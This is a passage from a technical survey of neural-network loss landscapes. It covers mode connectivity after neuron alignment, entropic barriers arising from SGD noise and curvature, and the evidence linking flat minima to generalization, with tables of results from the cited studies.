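When ρ = 0, the midpoint keeps only half the variance, which is why outdated batch-normalization statistics were a problem on paths between networks. For aligned neurons, ρ is typically about 0.4, so the midpoint keeps 70% of the variance, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but measurements also show the variance shrinking. It fell more than tenfold by the last layers of a VGG and a ResNet-50, and almost to zero in a 35-layer fully connected network. When activations in the last layers barely vary, the network gives nearly the same output for every input.

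REPAIR rescales and shifts each neuron in the interpolated network, so that its mean and standard deviation lie on the straight line between their values in the two endpoint networks. This takes one pass over about 5,000 training examples and no further training. It raised the test accuracy at the midpoint considerably:

| Networks | Data | Aligned only | Aligned and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
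| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, batch normalization | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, layer normalization | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The second and third rows explain why earlier papers disagreed. Singh and Jaggi used a more flexible matching method and still reached only 77% accuracy at the midpoint between two ResNet-18s, while Ainsworth and colleagues reported no barrier between wide ResNets. According to Jordan and colleagues, the results differ because Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced batch normalization with layer normalization. Layer normalization recomputes the scale of the activations for every input, which may stop the shrinkage from building up.

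Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected network is not strictly on the straight segment. The correction is zero at both ends and changes smoothly in between, so the corrected networks form a curve from A to the reordered B. If batch normalization follows every convolution, correcting only the convolutions amounts to recomputing the stored statistics, as Garipov and colleagues did on their curves, and the trained weights stay on the segment. For ResNet-50, this milder correction reached 53.2%.

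On ImageNet, the corrected barrier was still 20.1 points for ResNet-50 and 12.9 for the wider version. Greater width may remove the remaining barrier, but these numbers don't separate the effect of imperfect matching from that of real differences between the networks.

### Pairs and larger groups

Under the conjecture, each network has one neuron order that works with all the other networks. Experiments on pairs support only a weaker claim. *Git Re-Basin* and its successors mostly choose an order for network B to suit a particular network A, but *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that B might need a different order for a third network C. As evidence for the stronger claim, the 2024 paper reports that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider. It also finds that a single order can align two whole training runs, checkpoint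 by checkpoint.

*Git Re-Basin* extends its alignment method to many networks by matching each one to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that the average of networks that aren't yet aligned can itself have high loss. That paper instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on.

### Rotations in transformers

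Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers. Their layers all read from and add to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. If the normalization only divides this list by its overall size, rotating the stream and the surrounding weights to compensate leaves the output unchanged. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) rewrite the usual layer normalization in this form. They then search for a rotation or reflection of the residual stream, as well as orders for the feed-forward neurons and the attention heads.

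They tested small vision transformers and a reduced GPT-2, all with six layers. The loss barriers on test data were:

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

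The paper's abstract describes "low- and zero-barrier" paths, but those for GPT-2 are only low-barrier. A barrier of 0.41 means a perplexity about 1.5 times what the endpoint losses would predict. When Theus and colleagues aligned vision transformers of different widths, the loss also rose noticeably near the smaller model.

Learned matching trains the rotation and the orders to lower the loss of networks near the middle of the segment. It therefore optimizes directly for a flat segment, as training the control point of a Bezier curve does. The result is still meaningful because the aligned network has to compute exactly the same function as the original B. Learned matching starts from the weight-matching solution and hardly changes the orders, and most of the improvement comes from small adjustments to the rotation.

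Rotations and reorderings also have different implications for the number of regions. A rotation can happen gradually at constant loss, whereas a network can't be halfway through swapping two neurons without changing its function, unless it has neurons to spare. If the alignment is a rotation without a reflection, the barrier it removes was only an apparent barrier in the rewritten network's own landscape, and a path can go around it without any relabelling.

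Other architectures need their own versions of weight matching. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) develops one for networks that send each input to a few of many specialized subnetworks.

### Splitting one training run

Two networks can also end up linearly connected without any alignment, if they share enough of their training. Frankle and colleagues train a network for k steps, copy it, finish training both copies with different SGD noise, and measure the error barrier between them. With k = 0, this is the comparison in which only LeNet avoided a barrier. When the split came later, the barrier disappeared for the other networks too, from these points on (measured on test data):

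| Network | Data | Barrier gone from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

On training data, the barrier disappeared later for ResNet-50 and not at all for Inception-v3 within the range they tested.

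Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could have produced this pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training the copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for the full length after every split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The results were the same, so the pattern depends on the state of the network at the split.

Stability also predicted whether pruning would work. Frankle and colleagues removed the smallest weights from a trained network, reset the others to their values at step k, and retrained the network. The sparsest of these networks reached full accuracy only if there was no barrier between their own split copies. For ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights left, resetting to step 0 lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

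*Model Merging* (2026) summarizes the finding by saying that after the early phase, the outcome belongs to "a fixed, linearly connected region". That goes a little beyond the evidence, because two solutions can each be linearly connected to a third without being linearly connected to each other. In the ring-shaped valley (x² + y² − 1)², the straight segment between two solutions 30 degrees apart has a barrier of only 0.0045. Six such steps lead from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but the straight segment between those two points has a barrier of 1. Grouping solutions by linear connectivity can therefore make one valley look like several regions, so it doesn't give a reliable count.

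All the copies in one experiment start from the same point, so a vanishing barrier shows that training from that point leads to one region, but not how many regions other starting points lead to. Even when the loss is flat along the segment between two copies, the curvature can be higher in the middle than at the ends.

### A single changed weight

SGD noise acts at every step after the split, so the splitting experiment can't show how small a disturbance can separate two runs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) remove the noise. They copy a network, change one copy slightly, and train both on the same batches with the same image alterations.

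For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the initial weights by 0.01% of their size led to a large barrier at the end of training, and changing just one weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the size of the initial weights produced any. Wider, shallower networks and a slower warmup of the learning rate made training more stable, but even combined they didn't eliminate the barriers from changes at initialization.

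Despite the paper's title, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, although a simple linear model of a chaotic system would predict that they would.

The two copies start with their neurons in almost the same order, so comparing them tests whether neuron order explains every barrier. Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to the trained copies, and it didn't reduce the barrier. The copies' internal activations also differed more when the barrier was larger, and Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably learned different functions. This suggests that neuron order doesn't explain every barrier. However, weight matching also left barriers between independently trained ResNet-20s of normal width, so a better search might still find an order that removes the barrier.

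Starting from a pretrained network usually makes training far more stable, but longer pretraining doesn't always help. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two of the five language tasks. They also found that OLMo, a larger language model, became less stable with more pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can therefore still have a barrier between them, in some cases because they solve the task with different strategies.

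## Barriers that a flat path conceals

Curved paths of low loss connect independently trained solutions, yet training settles near one solution instead of drifting along such a path to another. This is puzzling because SGD noise keeps moving the network, and a flat path has no uphill stretch to stop it. Di Carlo and colleagues attribute the confinement to entropic barriers, which are stretches where the loss rises more steeply on either side of the path, causing the noise to push the network back.

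A training run may fail to drift along a flat path to another run's solution even if nothing pushes it back. Many training schedules cut the learning rate toward the end, which nearly stops the motion. A random walk in many dimensions also moves very little in any particular direction. If a network takes a million random steps of length 1 across a flat region with a million dimensions, it typically ends up about 1,000 from its starting point, but only about 1 from it in the direction of any given solution. Failure to reach another run's solution is therefore weak evidence of a barrier. Stronger evidence requires measuring how noise moves a network along a connecting path.

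### Training compared with glass

When a liquid cools quickly into a glass, its atoms get stuck in a disordered arrangement for a very long time. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks slow down during training for the same reason. They trained four kinds of network, from one with a single hidden layer to a ResNet-18, at constant learning rates. They measured the mean squared change in the weights between a time t_w and a later time t_w + t. In a glass, the equivalent change in atomic positions depends on t_w, because the longer the glass has existed, the longer it takes to rearrange, which physicists call aging.

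The networks also aged while their loss was falling, but stopped aging once it was close to zero. After Baity-Jesi and colleagues corrected for the changing strength of the gradient noise, the curves for different values of t_w roughly coincided and looked like ordinary diffusion. (The ResNet-18 runs were too short to show this clearly.) By contrast, the p-spin model, a standard mathematical model of a glass, keeps aging and gets stuck far above its lowest energy.

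Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that training slows down because more and more directions become flat, not because the network has to cross barriers. They found that training slowed down even in a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, which is probably wide enough to have no barriers. When they cut that network to 10 hidden neurons, its loss leveled off above zero and its motion resembled that of a glass.

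Di Carlo and colleagues cite this study as evidence that training stays in a single basin, but it supports only part of that claim. It suggests that large networks reach the bottom of the landscape without crossing barriers and then keep moving. It doesn't show whether the networks approach other solutions, because the total change in the weights combines movement in all directions.

### How noise creates a push along a flat valley

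The simplest example is a valley with a flat floor and walls of varying steepness,

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x².

The floor is the line x = 0, where V is zero for every y. The positive function g(y) is the curvature across the valley. On the floor, the gradient is zero. On either wall, the gradient also has a component along the valley, and a step downhill changes y in proportion to

−½ g′(y) x².

This always points toward smaller g, where the valley is wider. Noise keeps pushing the network up the walls, so on average it drifts in that direction.

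To calculate the size of the effect, suppose the noise has the same strength in all directions, with temperature T. In the long run, the probability of finding the network at (x, y) is then proportional to exp(−V/T). Adding up this probability over all x gives

P(y) ∝ ∫ exp(−g(y)x²/2T) dx = √(2πT/g(y)) ∝ g(y)^(−1/2).

A potential U gives a density proportional to exp(−U/T), so this is the density that an effective potential of

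(T/2) ln g(y)

would produce. The average push gives the same answer. At a given y, x² averages T/g, so the push along the valley is −(T/2) g′/g.

Di Carlo and colleagues give the effective potential as T ln g, but it should be (T/2) ln g, because they drop the ½ in V when they differentiate it. With the correct potential, doubling the curvature makes a place about 1.4 times less likely, not 2 times. The error does not change the direction of the push or affect their experiments. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, use the same kind of valley and keep the ½.

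With only one steep direction the effect is small, but a network has many, and each contributes its own factor of g^(−1/2). If 1,000 steep directions each become 1% steeper, the density falls by a factor of

1.01^(1,000/2) ≈ 145.

If the curvature doubled in all 1,000 directions, the factor would be 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰. So a change in curvature that is barely visible in any one slice could keep a network almost entirely out of a region.

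The same formula gives the size of the barrier on the ring-shaped valley when its walls are steeper at the top. Take the loss

V = (1 + 3 sin² θ)(x² + y² − 1)²,

where θ is the angle around the circle. The path from A = (−1, 0) to B = (1, 0) along the top is still perfectly flat, but the curvature across the valley is 8 at A and B and 32 at the top. With weak noise, the network is half as likely to be near the top as near an equally long stretch at A or B. With ten steep directions that all varied in this way, it would be about 1,000 times less likely.

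### Loss barriers and entropic barriers respond differently to noise

If the loss on the valley floor also varies, the effective potential is

L(y) + (T/2) Σ ln gᵢ(y),

where L(y) is the loss on the floor and the sum covers all the steep directions. A noisy run can therefore drift uphill in loss to reach a wider part of the valley. In the example with 1,000 directions, it would favour the wider part as long as the loss there was less than about 5T higher.

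*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) explains that an ordinary loss barrier gets harder to cross as noise falls, as it does with larger batches or smaller steps. At temperature T = 1, a run is about 150 times less likely to be at the top of a barrier of height 5 than at the bottom. At T = 0.5, it is about 22,000 times less likely. The entropic factor of 145 is the same at both temperatures.

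The network drifts faster with more noise, because the entropic push is proportional to T. With no noise, a network on the ring would stay where it started. With a little noise, it would eventually favour A and B as strongly as with more noise, but it would take longer to get there. In experiments, a faster return to an endpoint therefore shows a stronger push, but not necessarily a barrier that is harder to cross.

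In molecular simulation, a free-energy surface includes this entropic term because it averages over the coordinates it leaves out, whereas a slice holds them fixed. However, averaging can also hide barriers by combining states that look alike in the plotted coordinates. Krivov and Karplus (2004), in *Hidden complexity of free energy surfaces for peptide (protein) folding*, studied a 16-unit protein fragment whose surface looked simple when plotted against one or two variables, although the full surface had several separate low-energy basins among the unfolded states. Allen, Krivov and Paci (2009), in *Analysis of the Free-Energy Surface of Proteins from Reversible Folding Simulations*, found a similar problem in a simulated protein that folded more than 600 times. Plots against standard measures of folding showed two states, and which one was more stable depended on the measure. When they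 grouped the protein's shapes by how quickly it moved between them, they found five states.

### SGD noise is stronger in steep directions

The calculation above assumes equal noise in all directions, but SGD noise is usually stronger in directions where the loss curves more. Wei and Schwab explain why for a classifier that fits its data well. The Hessian of the loss is approximately the average outer product of each example's gradient with itself, and the same average determines how much the batch gradient varies in each direction.

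The stronger noise in a steep direction then cancels the stronger pull back to the valley floor. Wei and Schwab calculate that, when the batch is a small part of the data, x² averages about η/(2S) in every steep direction, where η is the learning rate and S is the batch size. The push along the valley is therefore proportional to the slope of Σgᵢ, the trace of the Hessian, instead of the slope of Σ ln gᵢ. When the batch contains the whole data set, the noise and the push both disappear.

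The two kinds of noise can push a network toward different parts of a valley. Suppose one curvature rises from 1,000 to 1,010 in one place, while ten others rise from 1 to 2 in another. Both changes add 10 to the trace, the sum of the curvatures, so noise that follows the curvature pushes against them equally. With equal noise in all directions, the first change makes the network 0.5% less likely to be in that place, while the second makes it 32 times less likely. Wei and Schwab built a four-parameter example in which the trace and the product of the curvatures tended to move in opposite directions. SGD-like noise lowered the trace, and equal noise lowered the product.

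Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, prove results of this kind in the limit of very small learning rates, for any pattern of noise and for smooth losses whose minima form a continuous surface. With equal noise in all directions, the network moves randomly along the surface while drifting toward a lower sum of the logarithms of the curvatures. If the noise comes from random errors added to the labels, the random motion along the surface disappears in the limit, leaving only a steady drift toward a lower trace. A rise in the trace along a zero-loss path would then stop the network completely.

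At learning rate η, this drift along a valley takes about 1/η² steps to move the network a noticeable distance, while the number of steps needed to jump over a loss barrier grows exponentially with 1/η. Ignoring constant factors, a learning rate of 0.01 gives about 10,000 steps for the drift and 10⁴³ for the jump. The drift can therefore matter even when jumps between valleys practically never happen.

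The theory also depends on noise continuing after the network has fitted its data. If a network trained with squared error fits every example exactly and there is no label noise, the gradient on every batch is zero. The network then stops moving, however much the curvature varies around it.

Researchers also disagree about how often SGD noise produces very large jumps. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, found heavy tails (extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian distribution). *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that larger batches barely changed this. But *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) consistently found light tails in its experiments. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic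 gradient descent* (2024) shows that a model with Gaussian noise can still produce a heavy-tailed distribution of weights. The simple valley formula requires x² to have a finite average, and it does not have one under the heavy-tailed distributions that Şimşekli and colleagues propose. The formula is therefore more reliable for the direction of the push than for its exact size.

### Rising curvature on flat paths

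Di Carlo and colleagues looked for these effects between Wide ResNet-16-4 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs from different random initializations. They connected pairs of trained networks with AutoNEB, which bends a chain of networks into a low-loss path. At each network in the chain, they estimated the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian.

The loss showed no barrier and was often lower between the ends of the path than at them. Both measures of curvature rose sharply away from the ends. For one path, Di Carlo and colleagues also estimated the leading part of the Hessian spectrum from 1,024 training images, and all of it shifted upward. With ten classes, 1,024 images can give at most 10,240 nonzero eigenvalues, so the estimate provides no information about the network's many other directions. It therefore doesn't support their description of the shift as an increase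 in curvature in every direction.

Di Carlo and colleagues argue that the rise in curvature was not a side effect of the lower loss, because the loss fell mainly between the first two networks in the chain and then stayed nearly constant, while the curvature kept rising.

Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the endpoints are unusually flat, rather than the path unusually steep. The endpoints had 200 epochs of noisy training to drift toward flatter places, while the networks inside the path had fewer. This would still produce a push toward the ends, and it fits the theory that noise favours flat places. But the size of the bump would then depend on how long and with how much noise each part of the path was trained.

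### Measuring the drift with projected SGD

To test whether the rising curvature actually pushes networks back, Di Carlo and colleagues started training from points inside a path. Ordinary SGD soon left the path and moved off in other directions, so they used a modified procedure:

1. Start with a network on the path.
2. Take 15 ordinary SGD steps.
3. Move the network to the closest point on the path.
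4. Repeat.

The 15 free steps are needed because projecting after every step would remove the effect the experiment was meant to measure. On the floor of the simple valley, x is zero, so the first step can move the network onto a wall but produces no entropic push. The sloping wall pushes the network along the valley only from the second step onward.

Networks that started partway along the path drifted back to the nearer end, and those that started farther from that end took longer. Near the end, they kept moving toward it even though the loss rose in that direction. Ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss would have moved them the other way.

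The drift was faster with smaller batches. It was also faster with larger learning rates, even after Di Carlo and colleagues corrected for step size by plotting distance against the number of updates times the learning rate. These results are the best evidence that noise causes the drift, because a slope in the loss alone would produce roughly the same drift at every batch size and, after the correction, at every learning rate.

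However, the size of the batch effect doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. If temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, doubling the batch should double the time it takes to drift back, but Di Carlo and colleagues found that this time grew roughly exponentially with batch size. The slope in the loss might explain some of the difference, because it opposes the entropic push. If the two cancelled at a batch size of 100, for example, going from a batch of 50 to one of 90 would make the drift take nine times as long, instead of 1.8 times.

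Adam and SGD with momentum both drifted back faster than plain SGD. Di Carlo and colleagues attribute this to a stronger response to changes in curvature, but the comparison is hard to interpret. With a typical momentum of 0.9, a steady push moves the weights about ten times as far as in plain SGD at the same learning rate, so some speedup is expected anyway. Adam rescales each weight's step, so its learning rate isn't directly comparable either.

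The experiment measures the push along one chosen path while the projection keeps the network from leaving it. Unrestricted SGD did leave the path, so the experiment doesn't show that a free network would return to the original solution. The main measurements also come from a single path, and the projection itself could favour some parts of a bent path over others. Running the same procedure with random noise but no loss would test for that bias.

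### Curvature between copies that split late

Di Carlo and colleagues also measured curvature along the straight line between copies of a network that shared only their first k epochs of training. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. As in the earlier splitting experiments, the loss barrier between the trained copies shrank quickly as k increased. The curvature was higher in the middle of the line than at the ends, and this bump persisted to larger values of k than the barrier did.

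To compare loss and curvature, Di Carlo and colleagues divided the largest value of each on the line by the smallest, measuring curvature by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. The loss ratio was larger than the curvature ratio when the copies split early, and smaller when they split late. The researchers infer that training first settles into a low-loss region, and that entropic forces matter more in determining where in that region it ends.

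The persistence of the curvature bump is a useful finding, but comparing the two ratios does not show which barrier is stronger. A loss barrier's effect depends on its height relative to the noise temperature, and a ratio doesn't give that height. An entropic barrier's effect depends on all the steep directions, not just the steepest. If only the largest eigenvalue doubled, the density in the simple valley would fall by a factor of just 1.4.

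They used projected SGD only on the AutoNEB paths, so they did not measure drift between the split copies, and the evidence for entropic barriers there is that curvature rises. Running projected SGD on these straight lines would be especially useful, because it would avoid the bends and the choice of path that complicate the AutoNEB experiment.

### Paths and parametrizations that could change the barrier

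A curved path can avoid a loss barrier that lies on the straight line between two solutions. Similarly, one path can have an entropic barrier that another avoids. For example, the ring could have steep walls along the upper arc and gentle walls along the lower one. Both arcs have zero loss, so a method that uses only loss could return either. If it returned the upper arc, the barrier measured on that path would be real, but it would not separate the solutions because the lower arc avoids it.

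Draxler and colleagues warn that AutoNEB can miss the best path even when paths are judged only by loss. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of paths introduces bias, but point out that straight lines between split copies, which have different biases, show similar curvature bumps. This makes it less likely that AutoNEB alone produced the bumps, but it doesn't rule out a path with smaller ones. Searching for paths with both low loss and low curvature would test this more directly.

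Smaller weights along the path could also produce part of the bump. When batch normalization follows a filter, halving the filter's weights leaves the normalized output almost unchanged but quadruples the loss's curvature in those weights. Curvature can therefore rise along a path simply because the weights are smaller there than at the endpoints. On a straight line between two perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, for example, the midpoint is about 30% shorter than the ends, which would double the curvature. Measuring the weight norms along the AutoNEB paths would show how much this effect contributes.

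Di Carlo and colleagues reply to the general objection about rescaling by arguing that SGD moves the actual weights, so the ordinary Hessian is the right one for studying its motion. They add that flat directions created by a symmetry produce no gradient. Both points are correct, but noisy steps can still cause a drift along those directions.

The two-weight network f(x) = w₂ relu(w₁x) shows how. Suppose its only example has input 1 and correct output 1, and training adds a random error of +δ or −δ to the label at each step. If s is the difference between the network's output and the noisy label, a step with learning rate η changes the weights to

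w₁ − ηs w₂ and w₂ − ηs w₁.

Squaring the updated weights and subtracting shows that each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²s². Near a solution, s² averages about δ², so the two weights slowly become equal in size. Starting from (10, 0.1), they drift toward (1, 1), and the largest Hessian eigenvalue falls from 100.01 to about 2. With η = 0.001 and δ = 1, w₁² − w₂² takes about a million steps to fall to 37% of its starting value.

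This drift follows the curvature, but the solutions at both ends compute the same function, so a push toward lower curvature can change the weights without changing the network's predictions. The endpoints of the AutoNEB paths came from independent runs and presumably differ in more than scale, but the drift there could still be partly a drift toward larger weights.

### Whether entropic barriers keep training away from overfitting

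Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest that entropic barriers might explain why long training often doesn't end in a badly overfitted solution. Low-loss paths may connect good solutions to badly overfitted ones, but rising curvature could keep noisy training from reaching the overfitted ones. They leave this conjecture to future research. Their drift measurements don't test it, because both ends of their path came from ordinary training and neither was chosen for generalizing badly.

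Wei and Schwab trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 40,000 correctly labeled images and others whose labels they had shuffled. They then removed the images with shuffled labels and continued with noiseless gradient descent until each network reached a minimum of the loss on the remaining images. These minima generalized worse than those from ordinary training.

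Wei and Schwab next restarted SGD from these solutions, using only the correctly labeled images. Although the training loss was already minimal, the networks moved away from them and their validation loss fell. To follow the valley floor, Wei and Schwab removed the noise at many points along each run and let the network settle. The settled networks formed a connected path of low training loss, along which the trace of the Hessian fell on average.

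This supports the idea that noise can move a network away from a solution that generalizes poorly without crossing a loss barrier. It doesn't show that a barrier would stop a network from moving in the opposite direction. Testing that would require starting from a solution that generalizes well and measuring the drift on a path toward one that doesn't.

Li, Wang and Arora prove that, for one simple model, the drift that label noise causes along the minima improves generalization. The model is linear, with each coefficient written as u² − v². When the inputs are random values of +1 or −1, the trace of the Hessian is proportional to the sum of u² + v² over all coefficients. For a given coefficient, u² + v² is smallest when u or v is zero, where it equals the coefficient's absolute value. Label noise therefore pushes the model toward solutions whose coefficients have a small total absolute value.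 Minimizing this total is a standard way to recover a rule that uses only a few inputs.

If the correct rule uses κ of d inputs, SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. For 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, κ ln d is about 92. Gradient descent without noise, started from very large weights, needs a number proportional to d. Even with 5,000 examples, its expected error is at least half that of a model that always predicts zero.

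That proof depends on the trace being a good measure of complexity for this model, and it may not be one for image classifiers. When Wei and Schwab followed ordinary training runs on CIFAR-10, the trace kept falling slightly while the validation loss rose.

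## What the pictures say about generalization

Papers that propose a training method sometimes plot the loss around their solution next to the loss around a baseline, and present the wider bowl as a reason their network does better on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) cites examples, including the 2021 paper that introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its weights.

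Getting from the plot to the conclusion takes three steps:

1. The solution looks wide on the plotted plane, so the training loss rises slowly around it in general.
2. The test loss is roughly the training loss shifted a short distance, so a slow rise keeps the two losses close together at the solution.
3. If the two losses are close together, the network makes few errors on new data.

### Where the inference can fail

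A wide bowl on a random plane is decent evidence about typical directions, but the plot can miss saddle points and a few very steep directions. If the plot isn't normalized, rescaling the weights can also change the bowl's width without changing what the network computes.

The assumption that the test loss is a perturbed copy of the training loss is old, and researchers still test its consequences. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), for example, examines whether sharpness predicts the gap between training and validation accuracy for networks trained with the Muon optimizer. In the simplest version, the whole landscape shifts by a small vector s. At a minimum of the training loss with Hessian H, the test loss is then higher than the training loss by about

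½ sᵀHs.

If s is random with variance σ² in every direction, this averages ½σ² times the trace of H. A random slice also measures the trace, so under this assumption it would measure almost exactly the right quantity.

But flat and sharp solutions need not shift by the same amount. Suppose a model with one weight w fits n examples of y = w\*x plus noise of variance σ², with the loss ½(wx − y)². The curvature h is the average of x². The noise moves the best-fitting weight away from w\* by a random amount with variance σ²/(nh). On new data of the same kind, the loss therefore exceeds its minimum by an average of

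½h · σ²/(nh) = σ²/(2n).

The curvature cancels out, because the wider bowl also has the larger shift.

A bad network can also have a small gap between training and test loss. For example, a network that gives the same output for every CIFAR-10 image has nearly the same loss on both sets, but it misclassifies 90% of the images.

### Eight ResNets judged by eye

Li and colleagues concluded from their filter-normalized plots that sharpness "correlates well with generalization error". One of their comparisons uses eight ResNet-56 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with these test errors:

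| | SGD, batch 128 | SGD, batch 4,096 | Adam, batch 128 | Adam, batch 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 8.26% | 13.93% | 9.55% | 14.30% |
| Weight decay | 5.89% | 10.59% | 7.67% | 12.36% |

They compared the sharpness of these networks by looking at the plots and reported no correlation coefficient. A standard choice would be Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the number of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs.

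Every small-batch network in the table has a lower test error than every large-batch one. The eight networks form 28 pairs, 16 of which match a small-batch network with a large-batch one. So a measure that reflected only batch size, ordering the networks at random within each group, would still have an average τ of 16/28, or 0.57. A visible difference in width between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that width itself matters.

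Large batches could raise test error for reasons other than sharpness. If the runs lasted the same number of epochs, as they did for VGG-9, the large-batch networks received only about 1/32 as many updates as the small-batch ones. Too little training might have caused both their higher error and their extra sharpness.

The plots that compare architectures have a different problem. Widening a network or adding skip connections changes the loss function, so these plots compare two landscapes rather than two places in the same one.

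A paper that plots only its own method and one baseline provides even weaker evidence. If the width of a minimum were unrelated to test error, the network with lower test error would still appear to have the wider minimum half of the time.

### Scale-adjusted sharpness in hundreds of networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their main measure is the greatest rise in training loss when every weight can change by up to a fixed fraction ρ of its own size:

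max L(w + δ) − L(w), where |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight i.

For the ImageNet networks, ρ was 0.002, so no weight changed by more than 0.2%. Because the allowed change is proportional to each weight's size, the rescaling that makes ordinary sharpness unreliable does not affect this measure. Each comparison included only networks with the same architecture and training set.

They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error correlate closely, from a weak one, that at least the flattest networks generalize well. These were the main results:

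| Networks | What differed between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet | augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | fine-tuning settings | failed to pick out the best; negative on altered kinds of image |
| 50 BERT models, MNLI | random seed only | at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | learning rate, SAM, augmentation | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version |
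| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | learning rate, SAM, augmentation | as low as −0.68 |

A τ of 0.30 means that sharpness ranks about 65% of pairs correctly, and a τ of −0.68 means that it ranks about 16% correctly, much worse than guessing. The vision transformers on ImageNet had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, so the weak correlations were not due to a lack of variation in test error. None of the groups supported even the weak hypothesis.

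The ImageNet networks had not fitted their training data completely, so the steepness of the loss at the solution could have outweighed its curvature. To address this in the CIFAR-10 experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each type and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%.

For ResNets trained with the same augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error, but this correlation did not hold across networks trained with different augmentation. Earlier studies that found a positive correlation may therefore have been right about the networks they tested, but the finding doesn't extend to a new method that changes the augmentation.

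Learning rate explains part of the pattern. Higher learning rates usually led to flatter solutions, and they often improve accuracy too when a ResNet is trained from scratch. But a high learning rate during fine-tuning damages features that CLIP learned from a far larger data set. The resulting networks were flatter but did worse on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of images.

Adjusting for weight size doesn't solve another scaling problem with classification losses. If a linear classifier gets an example right by a margin of 5, doubling its weights raises the margin to 10 and changes no predicted label, but even the scale-adjusted curvature falls by a factor of about 37. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements after dividing each example's output scores by their standard deviation, which removes this effect. The correlations were still weak or inconsistent.

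They also argue that no sharpness measure could work for every kind of data. In a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, one suitably scaled measure of average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while the worst-case version equals the largest absolute value. A solution with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) has an average sharpness of 1 and a worst-case sharpness of 1, while one with coefficients (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has 2 and 0.5. The first is therefore flatter on average, and the second is flatter in the worst case. Average sharpness is the better guide if the true rule uses only one input, and worst-case sharpness is better if the rule uses all the inputs equally.

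These results don't test filter-normalized plots directly, since the measure rescales individual weights and the main results concern the worst direction. But Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured the average rise in loss under random changes proportional to each weight, which is close to what a random slice shows. That average didn't consistently predict test error either. A single plane judged by eye is unlikely to do better than an average over many random directions.

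### Later evidence for and against flatness

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defends the link between flatness and generalization. It defines a measure of sharpness that doesn't depend on how the weights are parametrized, and reports that it tracks generalization on MNIST and CIFAR-10 across optimizers, batch sizes and learning rates. The paper acknowledges that the estimate it uses in practice is not exactly invariant. The data sets are also small, and a positive correlation under some settings on CIFAR-10 would not contradict the results above.

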